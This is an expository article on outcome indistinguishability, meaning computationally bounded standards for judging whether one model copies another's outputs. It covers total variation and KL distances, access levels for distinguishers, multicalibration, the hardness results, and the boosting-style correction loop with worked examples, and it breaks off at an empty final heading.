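# Outcome Indistinguishability and Computationally Bounded Standards for Copying a Model

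## Copying a model from its outputs, and how closeness is measured

Outcome indistinguishability is one of several standards for deciding whether one model is a good copy of another. In all of them, a *target* produces outputs. The target could be a language model answering prompts, or a small circuit that turns coin flips into strings of bits. A *copier* is an algorithm that receives some of those outputs and produces a *copy*, an efficient program that generates new outputs. The older standards require the copy's outputs to follow nearly the same probability distribution as the target's. Outcome indistinguishability and its relatives require only that no test with limited computing power can distinguish the copy's outputs from the target's.

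In the simplest version of the task, the copier gets independent samples from the target's distribution. In others it sends queries and reads the answers, as a customer of a language model does. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) was the first paper to treat the task as a computational problem, where the copier's running time counts as well as the number of samples it needs. The definition now in common use appears in *Free Fermion Distributions Are Hard to Learn* (2023). The target is an unknown distribution P from a known class, for instance over strings of n bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copier must output a generator (a program that turns random bits into samples) for some distribution Q within distance ε of P. The copier's running time may grow only polynomially in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, and the generator must also be efficient.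 δ allows for the chance that the samples are unrepresentative, and ε is the error allowed even when they are representative.

Risteski and Vuong (2026), in *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*, measure the distance between copier and target after fixing the samples the copier received, so a copier cannot pass by replaying them. Suppose the target outputs uniformly random 20-bit strings, and the copier stores 1,000 of them and repeats one at random. Its output is uniform when averaged over all the sample sets it might have received. With the samples fixed, however, it can produce at most 1,000 of about a million possible strings, so its distance from the target (defined below) is at least 0.999.

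### Generating, evaluating and recovering parameters

Producing fresh outputs, computing the probability of a given output, and working out the target's parameters (the numbers inside it) are three different tasks. A program for the first is a generator, and a program for the second is an evaluator. Kearns and colleagues showed that evaluating can be hard even when a generator is easy to learn. Their example has n output bits, each the OR of at most k hidden coin flips, and different output bits may share flips. When k is at least 3, computing the probability of a given output string can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody expects an efficient algorithm. But their copier reconstructs the whole circuit from samples, in polynomial time for any fixed k, and so generates from exactly the right distribution. Generating can also be harder than evaluating.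 Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, describes a construction by Naor in which anyone can compute probabilities, but generating a new valid output requires inverting a cryptographic function. Knowing the parameters may not make generation easy either. An Ising model is a distribution over strings of +1s and −1s, set by a table of pairwise couplings and a bias for each position. Risteski and Vuong built Ising models whose couplings an efficient algorithm can estimate from samples. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, however, no efficient algorithm can reliably generate fresh typical samples from these models, even given the exact couplings.

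Current generative models differ in the same way. Language models that produce one token at a time can both generate text and compute its probability. Tewari notes that generative adversarial networks can only generate. In this literature, "copying" mostly refers to generation.

### Total variation distance

The usual meaning of "within distance ε" is total variation distance, also known as statistical distance. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, writes it in two equal forms:

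$$d_{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_v |P(v)-Q(v)|=\max_S\,\big[P(S)-Q(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over single outputs v and the maximum over sets S of outputs. To see why the two expressions are equal, let S⁺ be the set of outputs to which P gives more probability than Q. Both distributions add up to 1, so P's excess over Q on S⁺ equals Q's excess over P on the remaining outputs. Each excess is therefore half the sum of absolute differences. No other set gives a larger P(S) − Q(S) than S⁺, because adding an output to S⁺ cannot raise the difference and removing one lowers it.

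The second form can be read as a test. A *distinguisher* is an algorithm that receives data from either the target or the copy and returns 0 or 1. Its *advantage* is the probability that it returns 1 on the target's data minus the probability that it returns 1 on the copy's. A deterministic distinguisher corresponds to the set S of outputs on which it returns 1, so its advantage on one sample is P(S) − Q(S). A randomized distinguisher is an average over such sets and cannot beat the best of them. Total variation distance is therefore the largest advantage any distinguisher could have on one sample, given unlimited time to decide whether an output lies in S⁺.

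Consider the case where a target coin lands heads 60% of the time and its copy is a fair coin. The probabilities differ by 0.1 for both heads and tails, and half the sum of these differences is 0.1. The best distinguisher answers 1 on heads, which happens with probability 0.6 for the target and 0.5 for the copy, also a difference of 0.1. Someone who sees one flip of a coin chosen at random from the two can name the right coin at most 55% of the time.

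That distance refers to a single sample, and the copy is easier to detect with more. If the distinguisher gets 100 flips and answers 1 when it counts at least 56 heads, it answers 1 about 82% of the time on the target and 14% of the time on the copy, an advantage of nearly 0.69. Anyone who can collect enough outputs can detect small errors in a copy, which is why definitions require the copier to reach any ε on request.

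### KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality

Kearns and colleagues did not use total variation distance. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the KL divergence is the average number of extra bits per output needed to store outputs of P using a code that is optimal for Q. For the two coins, with P the 60/40 coin, this is about 0.029 bits per flip, or 0.0201 in natural-log units. A copy that outputs uniformly random n-bit strings has a divergence of at most n bits, because any n-bit string can be stored in n bits.

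KL divergence is not symmetric, and it penalises a copy without limit for omitting outputs that the target produces. If a target coin lands on its edge once in a million flips, and a copy never does but otherwise behaves the same way, the total variation distance is one in a million but the KL divergence is infinite. That may be right for someone who cares about rare outputs, but it is strange for a test that sees a few thousand samples, because the test would rarely detect the difference.

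Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures, with KL in natural-log units:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

For a single flip, the bound is 0.1003, very close to the true distance of 0.1. It weakens as samples accumulate. KL divergence adds up over independent flips, so 100 flips have a divergence of 2.01 and the bound is slightly above 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists an alternative for this range, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which bounds the distance by $\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$. For the 100 flips this gives 0.93, which is loose compared with the true distance of 0.69 above but still informative.

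By Pinsker's inequality, a copier that achieves small KL divergence also achieves small total variation distance, but the edge-landing coin shows that the reverse fails. A proof that no efficient copier can get close in total variation distance therefore rules out closeness in KL divergence as well, while a proof about KL divergence alone leaves open whether an efficient copier can get close in total variation distance. Kearns and colleagues stated their hardness theorem for KL divergence. In *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, Xiao used total variation distance instead, which he considered sufficient for most applications, and noted that the results also hold for KL divergence after rescaling.

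### Distinguishers with limited computing power

Restricting a distinguisher can leave it unable to detect a large difference between two distributions. One of the samplers in the University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) outputs 8-bit strings that are random except that bits 2, 3 and 6 always contain an even number of ones. Only half of all 8-bit strings satisfy that condition, so the sampler's total variation distance from uniform is 1/2. Any two bits of the output are jointly uniform, so a distinguisher that may read only two positions has advantage 0. A distinguisher that reads bits 2, 3 and 6 can check the condition directly, which gives it advantage 1/2.

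Limiting a test to reading a few bits is artificial. The standard restriction is on total computation, which is conveniently measured by *circuit size*, the number of logic gates in a circuit. Checking the parity of bits 2, 3 and 6 takes two exclusive-or gates and a negation, so the circuit has size 3. The University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 7* (2023) defines two distributions as ε-indistinguishable by size-S circuits if every circuit with at most S gates has advantage below ε. Under that definition, even very small circuits can easily distinguish the sampler above from uniform.

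Two sequences of distributions P and Q, each with one distribution for every output length n, are *computationally indistinguishable* if every polynomial-time distinguisher has *negligible* advantage. This means that for every polynomial p, the advantage is below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. If an event has negligible probability, the probability that it happens at least once in a polynomial number of tries is also negligible, so an efficient distinguisher cannot rely on repeated attempts to succeed.

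The classic example is a pseudorandom generator, a fixed, efficient procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient distinguisher can tell from random bits. A generator that stretches 1,024 bits to 2,048 can produce at most 2¹⁰²⁴ of the 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible strings, so a distinguisher with unlimited time can list them all, check whether its string is on the list, and be right almost always. The total variation distance between the generator's output and the uniform distribution is therefore practically 1. But listing 2¹⁰²⁴ strings is infeasible, and if the generator is secure, there is no efficient shortcut.

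Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if *one-way functions* do, a theorem that Goldreich presents. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, because computing the product is fast and no published algorithm for an ordinary computer recovers the primes efficiently. One-way functions are also necessary and sufficient for the existence of two efficiently generated distributions that are far apart in total variation distance yet computationally indistinguishable. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would settle the P versus NP problem. Most of the field assumes that they do, and internet commerce relies on the same assumption.

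The last tool is the *pseudorandom function*, a keyed function that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one without the key, even if it can query the function on inputs of its choice. For instance, a 256-bit key can determine a random-looking 256-bit output for each of 2²⁵⁶ inputs, which are too many to list in a table. Goldreich shows how to build these functions from any pseudorandom generator. Kearns and colleagues used them to construct targets that no efficient algorithm can copy.

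### Fixed algorithms and circuits with facts written in

"Efficient distinguisher" can mean either a fixed algorithm or a family of circuits, and the difference matters more for copying than for most topics. A fixed algorithm is one program that handles every output length, written without knowing which target it would be used on. A family of circuits has a separate circuit for each length, and any of them may have facts about the target, or other facts, built in. Such a circuit only has to exist, even if there is no efficient way to find those facts. Cryptographers often demand security against circuits, as Xiao explains, because an adversary may have side-information about the system.

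Whether a copy succeeds can depend on whether the distinguisher may contain the target's secret key. Suppose the target outputs a random input x together with f(x), where f is a pseudorandom function with a secret key. Uniformly random bits are a successful copy against any efficient algorithm fixed before the key is drawn. But after the key is drawn, a circuit not much larger than the target can have the key built in, recompute f(x), and reject nearly everything the copy produces.

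A test on many samples can be reduced to a test on one if the distinguisher has the other samples it needs. Suppose a distinguisher has advantage δ when it sees s samples, and that the samples all come from the target at first and are replaced one at a time with the copy's. The effects of the s swaps add up to δ, so at least one swap contributes δ/s or more. A one-sample distinguisher can therefore get an advantage of at least δ/s by putting the sample it receives in that position and filling the other positions itself. If s is polynomial and δ is noticeable, δ/s is noticeable too, so a copy that passes every efficient one-sample test also passes efficient tests on many samples. However, a fixed algorithm that does not know the target may have no way to produce the target's samples. A circuit can have suitable samples written in, and Goldreich points out that the conclusion holds for circuits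 whether or not the two distributions can be generated efficiently.

A theorem that every efficient copier is far from some target in total variation distance guarantees that a distinguisher exists, but doesn't limit how long it takes to run. Risteski and Vuong observe that no efficient distinguisher can tell the targets of Kearns and colleagues from uniformly random bits. For their own targets, they give an efficient distinguisher that can tell the target from the output of any efficient copier. Nearly all existing hardness results concern total variation distance or something stricter, so they don't settle which of them still hold when a copy only has to be indistinguishable from the target by efficient distinguishers.

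## Outcome indistinguishability and its four levels of access

Outcome indistinguishability began as an answer to the question of what it means to say that one patient has a 70% chance of living another five years, when that patient will either survive or not. If a model sorts patients into a few broad types, the figure can mean that 70% of patients of that type survive. But a model that uses a patient's whole genome puts nearly everyone in a type of their own, leaving no group in which to count survivors. Even if we suppose that Nature assigns each patient a true probability and draws the outcome from it, outcomes alone cannot reveal those probabilities. They cannot even show whether any of the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, since every outcome may have been determined in advance.

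*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) requires that outcomes generated from a model's predictions look like real outcomes to every distinguisher in a chosen class. The predictions don't have to match the true probabilities. If the class contains all efficient algorithms, no efficient analyst can refute such a model by observation.

### The definition

Inputs i (patients, say) come from a fixed distribution, and every input has an outcome of 0 or 1. Nature is the target, and it gives input i the outcome 1 with probability $p^*_i$. The copy is a *predictor*, a function that assigns each input a probability $\tilde p_i$. To produce an outcome from the copy, one flips a coin with that bias. Write $o^*_i$ for the target's outcome and $\tilde o_i$ for the copy's. The copy satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI) for a class of distinguishers $\mathcal A$ and an error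 ε if, for every A in the class,

$$\Big|\Pr\big[A(i,o^*_i;\tilde p)=1\big]-\Pr\big[A(i,\tilde o_i;\tilde p)=1\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

The $\tilde p$ after the semicolon stands for whatever access the distinguisher has to the copy, which the four levels below spell out.

Inputs have the same distribution on both sides, so the copy has to supply only the outcomes. The copier sees the questions put to a model and the model's answers, and wants to build something that answers the same way. Oded Goldreich, in comments also titled *Outcome Indistinguishability*, notes that a copier is unlikely to see the same input twice, so its samples do not directly show the target's probabilities. He also points out that without access to the copy, the definition is ordinary computational indistinguishability restricted to pairs that agree on their first element. One difference is that ε here is a fixed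 number, such as 0.01, and need not be negligible, so the computation a copy requires can depend heavily on it.

Total variation distance here is the average of $|p^*_i-\tilde p_i|$ over inputs. This is because the probabilities of outcome 1 on input i differ by $|p^*_i-\tilde p_i|$, as do those of outcome 0, and the distance takes half the sum of these differences. If the class contains every distinguisher, however slow, OI requires only that this distance be at most ε.

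A stricter definition would compare the probabilities themselves by showing the distinguisher a real outcome together with either the true probability or the copy's prediction. Dwork and colleagues call this prediction indistinguishability and show that a trivial distinguisher makes it useless as a relaxation. Given an outcome o and a probability p, this distinguisher answers 0 with probability |o − p| and 1 otherwise. For a deterministic target, the true probability always equals the outcome, so the distinguisher always answers 1 when shown the true probability. If the copy predicts 1/2, the distinguisher answers 1 only half the time when shown that prediction. Whenever the target is deterministic or nearly so, a copy that passes this test must already be close to the target in total variation distance.

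Distinguishers also differ from the tests in the older literature on weather forecasting. A forecasting test has a pass mark, and forecasts that match Nature's true probabilities should pass with high probability, whatever those probabilities are. A distinguisher only requires the copy to trigger the answer 1 as often as the target does, however often that is. For example, a distinguisher might estimate the rate of outcome 1 in each of two groups and answer 0 with probability equal to the gap between the rates. If the target has equal rates in the two groups, a copy with unequal rates will trigger the answer 1 less often than the target does. A forecasting test cannot require equal rates, because correct forecasts would fail it if Nature's true rates differed between the groups.

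### Predicting 1/2 for a deterministic target

Suppose the true probability is 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half, and no efficient algorithm can tell from an input which half it is in. The previous section's pseudorandom-function target, with a one-bit output, is an example. Dwork and colleagues observe that predicting 1/2 for every input is then the best that limited computing power allows. The total variation distance between the deterministic target and this coin-flipping copy is 1/2, because the prediction is off by 1/2 on every input, yet no efficient distinguisher does noticeably better than guessing.

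This copy replaces a deterministic rule with coin flips, which is the reverse of what a pseudorandom generator does. The paper acknowledges that the example can be read in two ways. One reading is that a copier can build a model that withstands powerful scrutiny, and the other is that such a model can be wrong about every input without any efficient inspection revealing it.

### What the distinguisher may see

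Dwork and colleagues illustrate the levels with a medical board that audits a program that estimates five-year survival. The board gets patients' files with five-year outcomes that are either real or generated from the program's predictions.

With *no access*, the board has only the files and the outcomes. With *sample access*, it also sees the program's prediction for each patient in its sample. The prediction accompanies the real outcomes too, so the board compares $(i,o^*_i,\tilde p_i)$ with $(i,\tilde o_i,\tilde p_i)$. With *oracle access*, the board can also query the program on other patients, real or invented, for example to see how a prediction changes when the patient is ten years older. With *code access*, it can read the program's full code. A copy that satisfies OI at one level also satisfies it at the weaker levels, provided that the distinguishers at the stronger level have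 enough computing power to imitate those at the weaker ones. Under code access, they must therefore be large enough to run the copy.

Most of the extra power of oracle access comes from choosing the queries after seeing the patient. Suppose the board can study the program for as long as it likes beforehand, but must condense its findings into a short note and afterwards sees only patients, outcomes and predictions. For every possible note, there is a circuit of the same size with that note built in. A copy that passes the tests of all these circuits at the sample-access level therefore also passes the board's test. Dwork and colleagues call this variant lunchtime OI, after a type of attack in cryptography.

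The definition uses one sample at a time. For a board with m files, a copy with error ε/m on single samples has error at most ε on all m, by the swapping argument in the previous section. Under oracle access, even a distinguisher that does not know the target can do the swapping if it has real samples. It queries the copy on their inputs and replaces each outcome with a coin flip weighted by the copy's prediction.

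### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

No access and sample access match two conditions that Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018 to study fairness in prediction. Both start from a collection of input groups, which may overlap. A predictor is *multiaccurate* if its average prediction over each group is within α of the true average for that group. It is *multicalibrated* if, within each group, the inputs that receive prediction v have outcome 1 at a rate within α of v. The definition exempts values of v that are very rare within a group, because one could not check them with a modest sample.

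Each group S has a corresponding distinguisher that outputs 1 when the input is in S and the outcome is 1. Its advantage is the copy's average error on S multiplied by the share of inputs in S. If a group makes up 5% of patients and the copy's average prediction for them is off by 0.1, the advantage is 0.005. So OI guarantees multiaccuracy on small groups only if ε is small enough.

For the other direction, any deterministic distinguisher A defines two groups of inputs: those on which A would output 1 if the outcome were 1, and those on which it would output 1 if the outcome were 0. A's advantage is at most the sum of the copy's average errors on these groups. Multiaccuracy with α = ε/2 on all such groups therefore gives no-access OI with error ε. Checking whether an input is in either group takes one run of A, so simple distinguishers correspond to simple groups.

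The argument for sample access is the same, except that each group is now split by predicted value. The predictions must first be rounded to a grid of m values, which loses some precision. To guarantee multicalibration with error α on groups that each contain at least a share γ of the inputs, Dwork and colleagues need sample-access OI with error α²γ/m. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and ten grid values, that is 0.00005. In the other direction, multicalibration with error ε/4 is enough for OI with error ε.

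A small example shows how the two levels differ. Four types of input are equally common:

| Type | True rate of outcome 1 | Copy's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Suppose the distinguishers can tell only whether an input belongs to the group {1, 2} or to {3, 4}. The true average and the average prediction are both 0.6 in each group. Groups and outcomes therefore have the same joint distribution under the target and the copy, so every such distinguisher has advantage 0, even though the copy is wrong by 0.4 on every input.

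Suppose the distinguisher now sees the prediction and answers 1 when the prediction is 0.8 and the outcome is 1. Half of all inputs have prediction 0.8. On the copy's data, 80% of those have outcome 1, so the distinguisher answers 1 with probability 0.4. On the target's data only 40% do, so the probability is 0.2 and the advantage is 0.2. A distinguisher that also answers 1 when the prediction is 0.4 and the outcome is 0 answers 1 with probability 0.7 on the copy's data and 0.3 on the target's, for an advantage of 0.4, which equals the total variation distance.

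These distinguishers still cannot tell type 1 from type 2 on their own, but the copy's predictions separate the types for them. A copy that predicted 0.6 for everyone would not separate the types, and it would pass at both levels because 60% of each group has outcome 1. Its total variation distance from the target is 0.2, half that of the first copy.

### How large the copy must be

Dwork and colleagues prove that a small copy always exists, even when the target is arbitrarily complicated. The copy's size depends on the distinguishers and on ε but not on the target. In the table, s is the number of gates in a distinguisher and q is the number of queries it may make.

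| Access level | Size of a copy that suffices for any target |
|---|---|
| No access | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Sample access | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Oracle access | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Code access | $s^{2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

The proof starts from the constant prediction 1/2 and corrects it at most O(1/ε²) times, each time using a distinguisher that still has advantage above ε. At the two lower levels, each correction adds two copies of the distinguisher's circuit and a little arithmetic, so the predictor's total size grows in proportion to the distinguisher size s. Under oracle access, the distinguisher queries the current predictor, and the new circuit must include a copy of that predictor for each query. If the distinguisher makes q queries, each correction therefore multiplies the predictor's size by about 2q + 1.

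With ε = 0.1 and the hidden constants set to 1, the bound is 100 · s for sample access and 2¹⁰⁰ · s, or about 10³⁰ · s, for oracle access with just two queries.

The figure for code access applies to distinguishers whose size may grow as any fixed polynomial in the length of the copy's code. A larger copy therefore allows larger distinguishers, which is why the exponent is itself exponential. If the distinguishers grow much more slowly than the code, the figure is again polynomial in 1/ε.

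### Why queries make copying expensive

Dwork and colleagues construct targets for which any copy must do a great deal of computation to pass simple distinguishers that can query it. This is evidence that the bound for oracle access is not just the result of a wasteful proof.

Their main construction uses clique counting. A k-clique in a graph is a set of k vertices that are all joined to each other, and the best algorithms for counting k-cliques among n vertices take time that grows like n to a power proportional to k. The target's inputs come in levels. An input at level j is a graph, and its outcome is essentially one bit of information about how many j-cliques the graph contains. (The bit is the parity of a random selection of the count's binary digits, which is about as hard to compute as the count itself.)

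A distinguisher with a small time budget cannot count large cliques, but it can reduce counting j-cliques to counting (j − 1)-cliques. It counts the (j − 1)-cliques among each vertex's neighbours, adds up the results, and divides by j. In a graph of four vertices that are all joined to each other, every vertex has three neighbours with three edges among them, so the sum is 12, and dividing by 3 gives the correct number of triangles, 4. With oracle access, the distinguisher can get the (j − 1)-clique counts by querying the copy.

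The proof then works up from the lowest level, where the distinguisher computes the answer itself, so the copy must be right on most graphs. At each higher level, the distinguisher uses the copy's answers from the level below to compute the correct outcome and compares it with the outcome in its sample. The target's outcomes always match, so the copy's must match nearly as often. The copy's answers are useful even if they are right only on most graphs, because Goldreich and Rothblum had shown in 2018 how to count the cliques in any graph using answers for a modest number of random-looking graphs. At the top level, the copy must be able to count k-cliques.

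All the distinguishers run in time about n³, however large k is. If counting k-cliques takes time at least $n^{\alpha k}$ for some constant α > 0, no copy that runs noticeably faster than that can satisfy oracle-access OI with ε = 1/(100k). The required ε shrinks with k because each level holds only 1/k of the inputs. The copy therefore needs time of roughly $n^{\Omega(1/\varepsilon)}$, so some exponential dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable under this assumption. The general construction has size $n^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ for polynomial-size distinguishers, which leaves a gap between the two exponents.

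The theorem is a limited obstacle to copying. The target's own predictor passes every distinguisher with advantage 0, so a copy never needs to be larger than the target. The theorem rules out a copy that passes while using much less computation than the target. For any fixed k, the target and the copy both run in polynomial time.

A second construction replaces clique counting with a problem that is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It assumes only that BPP ≠ PSPACE, where BPP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time. Under that assumption, there is a target and a polynomial-sized collection of polynomial-time distinguishers with oracle access such that no polynomial-time copy passes them all. The construction requires ε to shrink polynomially with the input length. No polynomial-time algorithm can compute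 its target, so it has little bearing on someone copying an efficient model.

Dwork and colleagues argue that when courts use programs to score defendants' risk, auditors should at least be able to query the programs and should not have to rely on past predictions. They base this on the gap between sample access and oracle access. Given the assumptions, the theorems show that queries can expose copies that sample access cannot. But the theorems use targets designed to make queries useful, and they do not estimate how much queries would help with a real risk score.

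### The assumptions after the results of autumn 2026

Researchers had long assumed that clique counting and related problems could not be solved much faster than the best known algorithms solved them. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's model Claude, that refutes the standard hypotheses of this kind about 3SUM (finding three numbers that add up to zero) and shortest paths in graphs. It also refutes three hypotheses about cliques.

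Those three concern *weighted* cliques, where each edge carries a number and the task is to find a k-clique whose total weight is zero, smallest or largest. Their claim was that no algorithm beats the obvious running time of about $n^k$. The lower bound for OI uses unweighted counting, for which algorithms well below $n^k$ already existed, and it assumes only that the exponent grows in proportion to k. The new algorithm does not cast doubt on that kind of assumption, since it reduces the running time for weighted 30-cliques only from $n^{30}$ to about $n^{29.98}$. A similar saving for unweighted counting would undermine only a sharper version of the theorem, which assumes that the fastest known counting algorithms are optimal and concludes that a copy takes almost exactly as much computation as the target.

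One reason for believing that clique problems are hard has weakened. Dwork and colleagues cite a result that derives a lower bound for finding k-cliques from the k-SUM conjecture, which generalises 3SUM to k numbers. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) refuted that conjecture for every odd k. Better support comes from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula with three variables per clause, takes exponential time. Counting k-cliques in time $n^{o(k)}$ would refute this hypothesis. Refuting it would also refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams list among the conjectures that their algorithm does not affect.

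BPP ≠ PSPACE is a much safer assumption. If the two classes were equal, efficient algorithms could invert every function that is easy to compute, so one-way functions would not exist. Anyone who accepts the cryptographic assumption of the previous section has therefore already accepted this one. In November, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) covered the AI proofs of the Unique Games and Aaronson–Ambainis conjectures in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*. These proofs concern approximate optimization and quantum algorithms and do not affect either lower bound. Both bounds still hold under the same assumptions as in 2020.

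### Outcomes other than yes and no

A single probability fully describes a yes-or-no outcome, but for a hospital bill or a paragraph of text, a copy has to specify a whole distribution. In *Beyond Bernoulli*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022) found several reasonable ways to extend the definition to these outcomes.

The most direct is *Generative OI*. The copy assigns each input x a distribution M(x) over outcomes, and samples from M(x) must be indistinguishable from the target's outcomes even when the distinguisher can inspect M(x). This comes closest to copying a generative model, with x as the prompt and the outcome as the response. M(x) is difficult to write down because, as Goldreich notes, a distribution over ℓ-bit outcomes has 2^ℓ − 1 free parameters, which is over a million for 20 bits. Dwork and colleagues give a learning algorithm for large discrete sets of outcomes, but the resources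 it needs depend on how the copy represents its distributions.

*Parametric OI* saves space by fixing the shape of the distribution in advance. For example, the copy might predict only a mean and a variance, then draw outcomes from the bell curve with those values. This fails if the shape is wrong. If real bills are usually zero and occasionally huge, an efficient distinguisher can tell the bell curve's outcomes from real ones, whatever mean and variance the copy predicts.

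Two weaker versions let the copy predict statistics of the outcome without specifying its full distribution. *Existential OI* requires that a single generative model with exactly the predicted statistics fool all the distinguishers. *Oblivious OI* instead restricts the distinguishers to those whose probability of outputting 1 depends on the outcome's distribution only through the predicted statistics. For example, if outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the copy predicts their means, a distinguisher may output 1 with probability equal to the outcome. Oblivious OI is strictly weaker than existential OI because it allows a different model to fool each distinguisher, even if no single model fools them all.

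Oblivious OI is equivalent to a form of multicalibration, as in the yes-or-no case, but only for statistics whose value for a group is the average of its members' values. Variance is not such a statistic. For example, if half the patients in a group always have a bill of 0 and the other half always have a bill of 2, each patient's variance is 0 but the variance across the group is 1. A group in which every patient's bill is a fair coin flip between 0 and 2 has the same overall distribution. The remedy, which Jung and colleagues had used in 2021, is to compare only patients with the same predicted mean. Once the mean is fixed, the variance is the average squared outcome minus a constant, so it can be averaged over the group. Dwork and colleagues show that without this step, even Existential OI does not guarantee that the predicted variances are close to the true ones.

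## How an indistinguishable copy is constructed

The proof that a small copy always exists also gives a method for building one through a series of corrections. To find what to correct, the copier uses an *auditor*, an algorithm that finds a distinguisher with noticeable advantage whenever the class contains one.

### The correction loop

For a distinguisher A and an input i, let $g_A(i)=A(i,1)-A(i,0)$. This is 1 if A answers 1 only when the outcome is 1, −1 if A answers 1 only when the outcome is 0, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference to A's answer. On input i, A answers 1 with probability $A(i,0)+p^*_i\,g_A(i)$ when the target supplies the outcome and $A(i,0)+\tilde p_i\,g_A(i)$ when the copy does. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over inputs gives A's signed advantage:

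$$\Delta_A=\mathbb E_i\big[(p^*_i-\tilde p_i)\,g_A(i)\big]$$

So a distinguisher has an advantage when $g_A$ correlates with the copy's errors, and in that case $g_A$ also shows which way to move the predictions. The loop has four steps:

1. Predict 1/2 for every input.
2. Ask the auditor for a distinguisher A whose advantage, ignoring its sign, is above ε. If there is none, output the current predictions as the copy.
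3. If $\Delta_A$ is positive, add $\varepsilon\,g_A(i)$ to the prediction for every input i. If it is negative, subtract the same amount.
4. Replace any prediction below 0 with 0 and any prediction above 1 with 1, then return to step 2.

Distinguishers that see or query the copy's predictions use the current ones in each round, so the same loop serves all four access levels.

It isn't obvious that the loop ever stops. Raising the predictions for one group can spoil the average of another group that overlaps with it, and the auditor may then send the copier back to repair the damage. Dwork and colleagues rule out an endless cycle by tracking the mean squared error, $\mathbb E_i[(p^*_i-\tilde p_i)^2]$. It starts at no more than 1/4, because no probability is further than 1/2 from 1/2. Expanding the square shows that step 3 lowers it by

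$$2\varepsilon\,|\Delta_A|-\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_i\big[g_A(i)^2\big]>2\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^2=\varepsilon^2$$

The inequality holds because $|\Delta_A|$ is above ε and $g_A^2$ is at most 1. Step 4 never increases the error, since changing a prediction of 1.05 to 1 moves it closer to every possible true probability. Because the mean squared error cannot fall below 0, the loop makes fewer than $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ corrections. For ε = 0.1, it takes at most 25 rounds, including the last one, in which the auditor finds nothing.

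The copier cannot calculate this error because it depends on the unknown true probabilities, so the error is used only in the proof. In each round, the copier needs only the distinguisher and the sign of its advantage, and it can estimate the sign from samples. Dwork and colleagues use a slightly different step, half the measured advantage, which guarantees that the error falls by at least 3ε²/4 per round.

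The finished copy is 1/2 plus a series of small corrections, each computed by a distinguisher that could tell an earlier version of the copy from the original. This is a form of boosting, a technique that builds an accurate rule by adding up many weak ones. Researchers have also used boosting to improve language models.

### A worked example

Take the four equally common types of input again, with true rates of 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. This time one distinguisher outputs 1 when the type is 1 or 3 and the outcome is 1, and a second does the same for types 2 and 4. Let ε = 0.1.

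At the start, every prediction is 0.5. The first distinguisher has advantage 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15, where the first factor is the share of inputs in its group. This is above ε = 0.1, so the copier raises the predictions for types 1 and 3 to 0.6, which lowers the advantage to exactly 0.1. The second distinguisher's advantage is 0.05 in absolute value. Neither advantage is now above ε, so the loop stops after one correction.

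The copy now predicts 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and passes at ε = 0.1. Its total variation distance from the target is the average of 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which is 0.15. Its predictions are too low for types 1 and 3 and too high for types 2 and 4, and neither distinguisher checks both errors at once.

A combined distinguisher can. Suppose it answers 1 when the type is 1 or 3 and the outcome is 1, and also when the type is 2 or 4 and the outcome is 0. On the target's data it answers 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. On the copy's data the probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. The advantage of 0.15 equals the total variation distance, so no distinguisher could do better. If the class includes this distinguisher, the loop makes one more correction:

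| | Types 1 and 3 | Types 2 and 4 | Mean squared error | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.8 | 0.4 | | |
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| After the first correction | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| After the combined distinguisher's correction | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Lowering ε would also have helped here. With the original two distinguishers and ε = 0.01, the loop makes 36 corrections, far fewer than the proof's bound of 2,500, and stops at predictions of 0.78 and 0.42, which gives a total variation distance of 0.02. But this works only because the two groups separate the types that have different rates. With the earlier groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which have equal averages, the loop at ε = 0.01 ends with a prediction of 0.58 for every type. The distance stays at 0.2 however small ε is, so a closer copy requires different distinguishers.

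### What the auditor has to do

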